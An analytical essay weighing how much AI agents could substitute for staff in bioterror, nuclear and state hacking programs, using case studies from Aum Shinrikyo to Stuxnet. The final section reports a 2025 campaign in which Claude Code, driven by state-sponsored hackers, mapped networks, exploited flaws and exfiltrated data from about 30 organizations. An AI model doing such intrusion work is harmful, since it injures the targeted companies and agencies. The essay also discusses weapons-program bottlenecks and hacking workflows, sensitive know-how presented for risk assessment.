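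An agent could not have prevented a police raid, but it might have shortened the period in which one could happen. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error," Danzig and colleagues wrote in a passage that Fox News quoted. Their rule of thumb is that a bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks and a biological weapon months. If better advice had cut Aum's five years to two, the police would have had less than half as long to disrupt the work by accident. As at Stepnogorsk, though, the time needed for physical trials would have limited the saving.

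### The 2001 anthrax letters

Six years after the subway attack, someone mailed anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) gives the number of letters as four or five. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. These are the only deaths from a bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, according to Olvera in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a 2026 essay based on interviews with laboratory scientists.

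The FBI attributed the attack to Bruce Ivins, a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. Its investigators traced the anthrax to a single batch that Ivins had made and kept, according to the official summary quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010). Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and announced that he had "acted alone".

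No court tested the conclusion that Ivins was the attacker, and the scientific evidence for it is weaker than the official summary suggested. At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the bureau's scientific methods. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that the committee found the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. KPBS (2011) noted that this evidence therefore could not prove Ivins was the attacker either. The committee did not clear Ivins or assess the rest of the evidence against him. The Justice Department and the FBI replied that the science had given investigators a critical lead, and they stood by their conclusion.

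### Skill and access against headcount

If the FBI is right that Ivins acted alone, one expert with a laboratory made a biological weapon that worked, while Aum, a rich cult with several scientists and thousands of members, did not. In that case, skill and access mattered far more than the number of people. If Ivins was innocent or had help, the letters are no longer clear evidence that one person was enough, but Aum's failure would still suggest that a large membership helps little in making such a weapon.

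The comparison is about the ability to make a weapon, not the harm done. Aum's sarin killed four times as many people as the letters did. Bergen points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters did.

Ivins does not count as a small group either, because he had a state's facilities. The government had paid for the laboratory and employed him there for years, and his job gave him legal access to anthrax. The letters show what one person could add to work that others had done before 2001, but they do not show that one person could have managed without that work.

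The two cases may weaken the argument from staff numbers. Aum had more workers than it could use well, so extra workers, human or artificial, would not have removed the constraint that limited it most. Access to a laboratory may be just as scarce as skill. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organization, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with the private sector included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and assumed that one in ten had the rarest necessary knowledge, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough, which leaves 40 to 70 people.

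If AI gave that knowledge to everyone in Montague's starting group, the total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, but the other two conditions would still exclude 999 people in every thousand. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, so neither is a reliable count. Even the lower one implies that dozens of people have the means and do not use them, which supports Amodei's view that motive is scarce too.

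The cases can also be read as making expert-level AI more worrying. Aum had money, buildings, materials and a leader who wanted mass death, but it lacked an expert like Ivins. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that similar groups could do far more damage with AI assistance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) extends this concern to the anthrax letters, warning that people with less specialized knowledge and fewer resources could carry out similar attacks. Bergen also thinks that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier terrorists, who were often well educated, frequently in engineering.

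The two readings are compatible because they concern different kinds of help. The evidence from Aum counts against the idea that a shortage of workers protects the public, but it supports concern about an AI that can do what an experienced specialist does. Such an AI would be most dangerous if used by a group like Aum, which already had nearly everything else. It would help five people with no laboratory less, and it would have added little to what Ivins already knew.

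## Nuclear weapons: few people to design, many to produce the material

A nuclear bomb contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, and less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb uses, so a nuclear program has to make its own material in industrial plants. It must also design and assemble the weapon. AI agents would help much more with the design than with the plants, so their effect on who can get a bomb depends on which of these jobs has been the obstacle.

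### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, was little more than a theory in late 1942 but employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes this figure from a formerly secret personnel history. Construction crews at Hanford, in Washington State, lost about a fifth of their members every month, so the project kept hiring and had taken on about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 of them joined by August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The peak is a better measure of how much labor the project needed, because the larger totals also count the people hired to replace workers who left.

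Most of these people built or operated the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and at Hanford, which made plutonium. The construction camp at Hanford housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where Wellerstein puts employment at a couple of thousand at most, less than 2 percent of the project's peak workforce. That figure may be too low, since it comes from a chart of contractors' employees and could leave out soldiers. But the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the town's 1945 population at 6,000. Even if every resident had worked on the bomb, Los Alamos would have had less than 5 percent of the peak workforce.

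Spending followed a similar pattern, as figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* show.

| Part of the project | Spending to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
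| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) also divides the total of $1.89 billion into "plant" and "operations". Plant, which probably means construction and large one-off purchases, took 73 percent. If AI agents had done all the work of Los Alamos and the other research laboratories for free, and had eliminated every operating cost in the rest of the project, it would still have cost about $1.28 billion, two-thirds of the original total. The actual saving would have been smaller, because operating costs included electricity and raw materials as well as wages.

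The Manhattan Project was much larger than one bomb required. The government wanted to be able to keep producing bombs, and it built heavy water plants as a backup in case the Hanford reactors did not work as planned. As with the Soviet biological program, the size of the workforce is therefore a poor guide to the minimum number of people needed to make one bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts referred to the question of which country would be next as the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed weapons for the US government, began a secret test of whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organization at George Washington University, has published declassified records of the experiment.

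Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to avoid all classified information but could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. A committee supervised them entirely in writing, so that nobody could give away the right answer through a facial expression.

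The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years. They chose the harder of the two known types of weapon, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results, and the physicists thought they could have finished a design of the easier type much sooner.

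After their last briefing at Livermore, Dobson and Selden finally learned whether their design would have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited their report, told them their design would have produced an explosion of about the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Frank was judging the design on paper, since nobody built the bomb.

Frank also doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of research published since 1945. They assumed that their imaginary country had the workshops and explosives plants it would need.

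The experiment therefore left out the stage at which the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant failed, which was turning correct documents into a working product. Frank thought understanding was much harder to pass on than a few pages of secrets. The three physicists showed that newcomers could gain enough understanding to design a bomb, but not that they could make one.

According to an estimate in the records, facilities to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The physicists spent three person-years on the entire experiment. If the production staff numbered 300, they would do that much work every four days, so an agent that completely replaced the physicists would save the country only a tiny part of the labor it needed.

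Between 1945 and 1967, published research reduced the staff needed for a credible paper design of a nuclear weapon from a large laboratory, Los Alamos, to three people. The comparison is rough because Los Alamos did much more than produce a paper design. But if a shortage of designers had been the main obstacle for small groups, some might have built a bomb in the decades since, and none is known to have done so. Lack of motive could be part of the reason, as Amodei argues for biological attacks.

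### South Africa's small workforce

South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and in 1993 admitted they had existed. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), Kelley draws on his visits as an inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency. In about 20 years, the program completed six devices and left a seventh unfinished. Kelley counts five of the six as weapons, because the other was fit only for an underground demonstration.

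The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) estimates that South Africa's weapons program employed about 70 people in the early 1980s and about 230 in 1989, only about half of whom worked directly on nuclear explosives or weapons. About 400 people took part over 23 years. The Institute for Science and International Security gives higher figures of about 100 in the early 1980s and 300 in 1989. Of the 100 employed in the early 1980s, only 20 built the devices, and most of the others worked in administration and security.

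Few of the staff were elite scientists. In the university's survey of 118 former employees, 11 percent had doctorates and about a third had diplomas from technical colleges. Most of the graduates were engineers. On average they had joined the program before turning 30.

These figures leave out the plant that enriched the uranium, which employed 250 people in three shifts, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. So by 1989 about as many people worked on the weapons as operated the plant, a much more even division than in the Manhattan Project. The 250 do not include the people who developed and built the plant, mined the uranium or generated the electricity.

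The plant cost much more than the weapons work. ISIS puts the weapons budget in the early 1980s at about 10 million rand a year. Auf der Heyde (1993), in *The South African nuclear fuel industry*, lists 173 million rand of state funding for the enrichment corporation in the 1981–82 financial year, but this also paid for a much larger commercial plant. A fairer comparison is with 1975 to 1978, before construction of the commercial plant began, when the corporation received an average of 48 million rand a year. That is nearly five times the later weapons budget, even without adjusting for inflation.

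Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, puts the total cost of the weapons program at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the time he wrote. He concludes that a reasonably advanced industrial country can both enrich uranium and build a simple bomb. South Africa already had such an economy, its own uranium as a by-product of gold mining, and nuclear scientists trained in Europe and the United States, so its 400 weapons workers did not have to create these.

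### What held the South African program back

A shortage of enriched uranium delayed South Africa's first bomb, so more designers, human or AI, would not have given the country a working bomb any earlier. The designers had a device ready in 1977 and a smaller one in 1978, but the enrichment plant did not produce enough uranium for either until the second half of 1979. The smaller device received its uranium that November. A chemical accident had stopped the plant in August, and it did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981.

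Engineering became a more serious problem later. Stumpf describes orderly production of less than one device a year after 1982, in step with the plant's output, but Kelley writes that the program delivered no usable weapon between 1982 and 1988 because the mechanical design had a serious safety defect. In Kelley's account, the engineers who had taken over from the nuclear scientists were good at manufacturing and security but did not understand physics, and the armed forces showed little interest and set few requirements.

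ISIS attributes the slow pace partly to very strict safety and reliability standards, and partly to secrecy, which forced the staff to make many parts themselves. A competent AI agent might have found the defect sooner or made up for the engineers' weak physics. This episode is the best evidence in the South African case for the value of skilled labor. It concerns the step from a crude device to a weapon that a government would let its air force carry. Only a program that already had enriched uranium could reach that step.

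### Labor that needs a plant

Agents could help to plan a plant to produce nuclear material, but people would still have to build and repair it, as with Aum's chemical plant. The Manhattan Project used over half of the Army's construction labor in 1943, according to an estimate in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

Operating jobs may be easier to automate than construction jobs, but automating them helps only a group that already has a plant. Even if agents had done all 250 jobs at the South African plant, it would still have needed uranium, spare parts and a great deal of electricity. Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of all the electricity generated in the United States, according to figures Wellerstein cites.

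Wellerstein writes that the scientists in Germany's wartime nuclear program were mistaken about several things but not too far behind in their understanding. They came nowhere near a bomb because the program never reached industrial production. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made the same point about his own colleagues in 1945, when he told Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

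### Help for states

Agents could plausibly help a state to run or hide the plants themselves. The South African plant needed years of trial and error before it produced much enriched uranium, and sanctions forced its staff to solve some problems that they would otherwise have paid foreign suppliers to solve. Agents might have shortened this work, and perhaps also the long interruption after the accident. But they could not have shortened all of it, because the process itself was slow to reach the necessary enrichment level. The plant first ran in full in March 1977 and did not yield any highly enriched uranium until January 1978.

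Agents might also help a state keep a plant secret by reducing the number of people who know about it. By 1970 so many people and organizations knew of South Africa's enrichment work that the government announced it, claiming its purpose was commercial. The later weapons factory was easier to hide. It occupied one plain building on a vehicle-testing ground, behind a sign that read "Workshop". Soviet intelligence detected the program's desert test site in 1977, apparently by satellite, so a smaller staff would have done less to keep that site secret.

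These advantages could matter a great deal to a government with money and territory but few nuclear engineers, but they would not be enough for a small group. South Africa's plant could produce roughly enough uranium for one bomb a year, and only because the state paid for it, supplied it and protected it for almost two decades. Ten people with excellent agents would have to build a comparable plant and keep the police away from it throughout.

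A small group could avoid producing the material only by stealing or buying it. Design skill would then matter much more, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that the group would not need many designers. Selden thought a terrorist group could make a bomb if its members were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". AI agents might supply some of the technical skill, but the group would still have to obtain the uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. At the South African weapons factory, staff weighed the uranium every morning and evening, and a complete device could leave the vault only if the head of government and three ministers each entered part of a code.

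## State hacking units: who works in them and what they do

Hacking is mostly reading, writing code and operating computers remotely, and it requires no uranium or production plant. Replacing staff with AI agents should therefore help a hacking program more than a weapons program. How much it helps depends on what the staff of hacking units do and how many of them a single attack requires.

### Estimates of staff

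| Force | Staff | Basis of the estimate | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking arm of the US National Security Agency, 2013 | over 1,000 | unnamed sources | everyone, including about 600 operators |
| China's Unit 61398, 2013 | hundreds, perhaps thousands | size of its buildings | everyone on the site |
| US Cyber Mission Force | 6,200 | official plan | attack, defense and support teams |
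| China as a whole | over 175,000 | remark by the FBI's director | "hackers", undefined |

The American figure of 1,000 comes from Aid's *Inside the NSA's Ultra-Secret Hacking Group* and is for Tailored Access Operations (TAO), which the National Security Agency (NSA) set up in 1997. It includes intelligence analysts, targeting specialists, hardware and software designers and electrical engineers. The 600 operators, who break into foreign computers, worked in shifts around the clock, according to Aid. A former official also gave the number of operators as 600 for 2007, and the unit kept growing, so that number may have been out of date by 2013.

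Those 1,000 people were divided among many operations. According to an internal NSA newsletter from September 2004, reproduced in The Intercept's *Expanding Endpoint Operations*, TAO ran 20 to 25 operations a day, and a new center was expected to raise that to over 100. Dividing 1,000 people by 100 daily operations gives ten people per operation. This estimate is very rough because the two figures are nine years apart and the newsletter may have counted short sessions rather than whole campaigns.

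Unit 61398 is a Chinese military unit in Shanghai that stole data from foreign companies. The security company Mandiant (2013) inferred the unit's size from its premises, including a 12-story building of 130,663 square feet. At 150 square feet per worker, that building would hold about 870 people. That figure would include any cooks or accountants as well as hackers, and it leaves out the unit's other buildings.

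The Cyber Mission Force conducts the US military's cyber operations. Of its 133 teams, 68 defend the military's own networks, 27 conduct or support operations abroad, 13 protect the country against major attacks and 25 provide analysis and planning (Heritage Foundation, 2022). If all teams were the same size, the 27 teams working on operations abroad would have about 1,250 people, a fifth of the total. The Pentagon expected the force to cost $1.878 billion over five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

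Even official counts depend on which positions they include. The GAO, which audits the US government, left more than 3,000 Navy positions aboard ships out of its count of cyber staff because the Defense Department had no consistent and reliable way to identify the people in them. The figure for China is the least informative. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) says that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied it. For North Korea, the report gives spending instead of staff numbers, citing allegations that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10 to 20 percent of its military budget.

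Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies military hacking, thinks headcounts are a poor measure of a hacking unit's ability. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he contrasts them with counts of fighter jets, which give at least a rough idea of what an air force can do. Fifty skilled hackers may achieve more than 500 less skilled ones. Germany's cyber command looks large, for example, but many of its staff do ordinary IT work.

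### The work of an operation

In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) lists five things a cyber force needs: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and an organization. He considers people the most important, and includes many who are not hackers.

An operation starts with research on the target. Specialists called targeteers nominate targets, estimate collateral damage and check that the plan will not interfere with another operation. Other staff map the target's network. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, maintains a database of computers used by network engineers around the world, because these engineers have access to much of their employers' data. GCHQ's intrusion into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom moved in stages through 2010 and 2011 before reaching the core of the network.

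Other staff search for flaws in software. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Smeets thinks outsiders exaggerate their importance. A 2016 study by Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded that the US government was keeping dozens a year for its own use, not hundreds. Rob Joyce, who then led TAO, said that persistent attackers would get into any large network without zero-days. Known flaws often remain usable for months. Makers of industrial control systems, for example, took 150 days on average to issue a fix. In December 2016 the Russian military hacking group Sandworm used a known flaw when it cut power to part of Ukraine.

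Developers write the software that operators use inside a network. TAO has one branch for this work, another for techniques of getting in undetected, and a third for hardware and infrastructure. Infrastructure includes the servers and internet addresses that attackers use to send commands and receive stolen data. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Someone also has to register accounts and buy tools from private companies.

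Testing a tool may be harder than finding the flaw it exploits. Dan Geer, a computer security expert whom Smeets quotes, thinks the greater difficulty is knowing what the tool will encounter in the target's network and how to cope with it. Units therefore practice on a cyber range, an artificial network that imitates real ones. RAND reports that the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training.

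Operators must get in, extend their access and remain unnoticed while they work, and the intrusion can fail at any stage. Some operators need help from people at the target's location. The NSA's Tailored Access Operations (TAO) unit has a branch, partly staffed by people on loan from the CIA and FBI, that arranges for CIA agents to plant devices on equipment overseas.

Someone has to read stolen data before a hacking unit can use it. Unit 61398 required its personnel to know English. Mandiant believed the hackers also needed linguists, researchers and people to pass the material to whoever had requested it, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese Military Tied To Major Cyberespionage Operation*. Smeets says criminals now use AI to quickly assess stolen files in languages they don't speak.

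Lawyers and commanders take part throughout a state's hacking operations. In 2016 US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in Operation Glowing Symphony, and legal experts helped write the operation's notification plan, mission checklist and authorization process. A criminal gang doesn't need lawyers to check that it complies with the law of war, or staff to deal with allied governments and the press. A state's cyber force therefore has more staff than an attack requires, although a gang still needs most of the technical roles to enter a well-defended network.

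### Why many states have weak cyber forces

More than 40 states have publicly established a military cyber command, but few of them do much hacking. *No shortcuts* (Nakayama 2023), a review of Smeets's book of the same name, lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the active ones. The rest have government budgets and can recruit openly, which a small group cannot, so money and the right to hire are evidently not enough to produce an active hacking program.

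Smeets blames a lack of practice for much of this. Some commands may operate only in wartime, so their staff spend years on exercises and often leave for companies or intelligence agencies where they can do real work. Skills fade without use, and a team may be unable to repeat an impressive operation ten years later. Training is also hard to standardize. Some countries thought six weeks would be enough, while others decided that operators needed at least a year. Many of the best hackers learned by experimenting for fun as children, and much of their skill is tacit knowledge that is hard to teach in a military course.

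AI agents could remove some of these obstacles. A command could run many copies of a capable agent without worrying about resignations or lost knowledge. But agents would not change the law that forbids a command to operate in peacetime or provide knowledge of how a particular foreign network behaves.

Smeets stresses that only some attacks are hard. He compares hacking to stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can steal one from a car parked on a dark street, but stealing one from a particular car at exactly 2 p.m., while the car is moving, requires planning, surveillance and probably a team. He thinks one hacking course is enough for an attacker who doesn't care whom the attack hits or when. According to an American University review of his book, governments with strong legal constraints tend to choose targeted operations, which require custom-made tools and detailed knowledge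 of the victim's systems. A small group that ignores the law can choose easier, untargeted attacks.

The easier kind of attack can still do enormous damage. In 2017 Sandworm released NotPetya, which entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world, including to Russia. It destroyed data and caused billions of dollars in losses. NotPetya spread so widely because it used tools leaked from US intelligence, so the attackers could copy the NSA staff's difficult work for free. A small group can therefore benefit from the labor of a large staff without employing anyone or using AI agents. This is a major difference from nuclear weapons, where the labor produces a scarce metal that can't be copied.

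But leaked tools do not guarantee success. North Korean hackers used the same leak for WannaCry, which locked victims out of their computers and demanded payment. It disrupted Britain's National Health Service but made very little money, partly because it was poorly developed.

Small groups can also carry out some targeted attacks. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who want to overthrow Alexander Lukashenko's government, disrupted railways that carried Russian military supplies toward Ukraine. They have since attracted much less attention, and Smeets wonders whether the group was too small to keep up the pace. If so, agents would be more useful to it for sustaining a campaign than for enabling the first attack.

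### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It became public in 2010, and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel. Smeets calls it the most famous case of a government trying to pass off a cyberattack as an accident. One version closed valves, and another changed the centrifuges' speed. The attackers made the failures look random, so many of the Iranian scientists thought they had made mistakes, and some lost their jobs.

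This deception made the operation much harder because the attackers had to know exactly what equipment Natanz used and how it would respond to small changes. To test the code repeatedly, they mapped the plant and built a copy of part of it with centrifuges that had belonged to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Smeets infers that the team needed nuclear scientists and other specialists to make the copy accurate.

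The site's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the attackers also needed a way in. A Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped collect information about the centrifuges, and the attackers used that information to update and install the malware.

Getting Stuxnet approved took further work, and lawyers were closely involved. The program ran for years, under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Obama worried about its legality but preferred it to bombing the Natanz plant. Despite this care, Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz and infected computers in many countries, including the United States. It did not damage them, but removing it was expensive.

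AI agents could have done much of the programming for Stuxnet and could have studied the technical documents faster than people. They could not have supplied the centrifuges or taken the mole's place inside the plant. A software simulation might have replaced some of the testing, but Smeets cautions that even good cyber ranges reproduce real systems imperfectly. A lack of programmers would therefore probably not be the main obstacle for a small group that wanted to repeat the operation.

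Few attackers need to be so careful. A group linked to Iran wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which was bound to notice at once. Attackers who accept immediate discovery do not have to make the damage look like an accident, so they have much less need for a replica. They must still find a way in, and an isolated plant is far harder to reach than an office network.

### RAND's five levels

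Attackers are difficult to compare because they differ in staff, skill, money and time. RAND sorts them into five operational capacity levels, which it devised to help AI companies judge what kind of attacker their security could stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Resources already in place |
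|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | none |
| OC2 | 1 broadly capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 from various professions | 1 year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
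| OC5 | 1,000 with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each row describes the most capable operation at that level. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but it reserves OC5 for the few that the most capable states consider most important. Stuxnet seems to belong at OC5. RAND developed the scale with experts and describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum, so the round numbers are informed judgments rather than averages of real operations.

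A small group, as defined at the start, can reach OC3 at most. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years. An OC4 operation takes 100 person-years, or 20 times as much labor, and an OC5 operation that lasted three years would take 3,000, or 600 times as much. Agents could plausibly supply that much computer work, but RAND's higher levels also include experts in human intelligence and physical operations, and governments that can intercept communications and protect their hackers from arrest.

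The budgets also leave out much of what makes states strong. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 person-years, or $100,000 for each, which would pay the staff and little else. Under the definition, the attacker already has the infrastructure. RAND similarly notes that an exploitable flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that maintains a stock of them pays much less for one more attack than a newcomer does.

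This difference gives the feasibility claim some support, because if agents make exploits, tools and infrastructure cheap to build, the newcomer saves more than the state, which has already paid for them. The newcomer saves only on what agents can build with a computer.

Many attacks do not require a high OC level. RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal an AI model from an average technology company. Experts judged only eight of them infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. In the 2026 study, experts thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. A shortage of staff was therefore never much of an obstacle to attacking a careless company.

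OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior member of a research team. RAND groups them with ten outside professionals because defending against either takes a similar investment. This suggests that one person's access can make up for the lack of a team, as do the anthrax letters if the FBI is right about Ivins.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). North Korea denies it. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) bases its account of the attack on Binance's initial report.

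The preparation took more than four months. In June an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said the hackers had advertised it so that it appeared above the real version in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallet team and what their roles were.

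In September they reached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The engineer interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive online and downloaded malicious code. On October 20 the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. They waited nine more days before making the first withdrawals, which took four minutes. The last came nearly four hours later, while Binance was still trying to shut them out.

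AI helped with one step of the attack, and the hackers did not have to supply it themselves. The other steps relied on older methods, such as the fake job interview, which security experts have warned about for years. The interview required an invented company, a suitable victim and someone who could convincingly play the chief executive. Much of this record-breaking attack consisted of gaining the trust of a few employees and waiting. AI can now imitate faces and voices, so the theft does not prove that only people could have done this work.

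None of the steps Binance describes obviously required hundreds of people. A fictitious company, tampered software and several months of patience are within the limits of OC3, so ten skilled criminals might have managed something similar. But the successful attack was one of many attempts. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX described the exchange as "just getting barraged". AI agents could help a small group make more attempts, but they would not give it a government's protection after each failure.

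For North Korea, cheaper labor probably matters less. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving the hackers with roughly $3.45 billion. If the FBI's attribution is correct and the hackers can turn that into usable money, it would pay for four to nine years of cyber operations at the rates RAND cites. A unit with that income can afford its staff, so AI agents would help it mainly if skilled and trustworthy people are hard to find.

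## The 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said there were up to four, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

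Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and believes the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

### The work in each phase

Before the campaign, people wrote software that divided an attack into tasks, assigned the tasks to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Klein told CyberScoop, in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that writing it was the hardest part of the operation. Once the software existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

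Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The table matches each phase with a job in the kind of hacking unit that Smeets describes.

| Phase | Job for a person | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | targeteer | very little | chose each target and started the software |
| Mapping networks | network analyst | listed systems and looked for weak points | gave general direction |
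| Finding a way in | exploit developer | found flaws, then wrote and tested code to use them | approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | operator | collected login details and worked out what each one opened | approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | intelligence analyst | searched databases and sorted the contents by value | approved what to take |
| Keeping records | reporting officer | documented every stage | used the records to plan and to hand over work |

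Claude mapped several targets at once and kept separate notes on each. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a way in, while the operator worked for two to ten minutes. In another, it spent two to six hours collecting data, while the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. Claude's records let one operator take over from another, or resume an attack days later, without reconstructing what had happened.

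According to Anthropic's summary, people had to step in at perhaps four to six important points in each hacking campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, 30 targets would have required at most 180 human decisions, and fewer if some attacks ended early.

### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic has applied this figure to several different quantities. In its full report, it applies the figure to "tactical work" and puts people's share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In its summary, it applies the figure to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that the figure referred to the human tasks an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Tactical work excludes choosing targets and probably also the weeks or months people spent writing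 the software, but a campaign includes both.

The company based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests to Claude and the pattern of activity. Such data are better for counting steps than for measuring difficulty. Checking a thousand addresses for weak points can take a thousand times as many steps as deciding to break into a government agency. If Klein is right that writing the software was the hardest job, people did that job, and the percentage may not count it at all.

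The figure isn't simply a share of hours either. In the two examples that give times, people contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the combined working time, if their shortest times go with Claude's shortest and their longest with Claude's longest. By that measure Claude's share would be over 90 percent. But an hour of Claude's work is not equivalent to an hour of a hacker's, because Claude sometimes made several requests per second.

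Some of Claude's share was also work that a human team would have done with existing tools, such as scanners and password crackers. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the report was hard to interpret because it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

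### Why a share of steps is not a share of staff

Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. If Claude did 80 to 90 percent of that team's labor, the rest would occupy one or two people. A team of ten could then attack five to ten times as many targets, provided that staff time was what limited the number.

This calculation assumes that one or two people can do everything that remains. If each of the ten has a different specialty and spends a tenth of the week on judgments that only they can make, agents could take over 90 percent of the work and the team would still need all ten specialists, each for half a day a week. If one experienced hacker could make all of the judgments, agents doing the same share of the work would replace nine people. The approvals in Anthropic's examples took only minutes, which suggests that a generalist could have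 handled them, but a quick decision may depend on years of experience.

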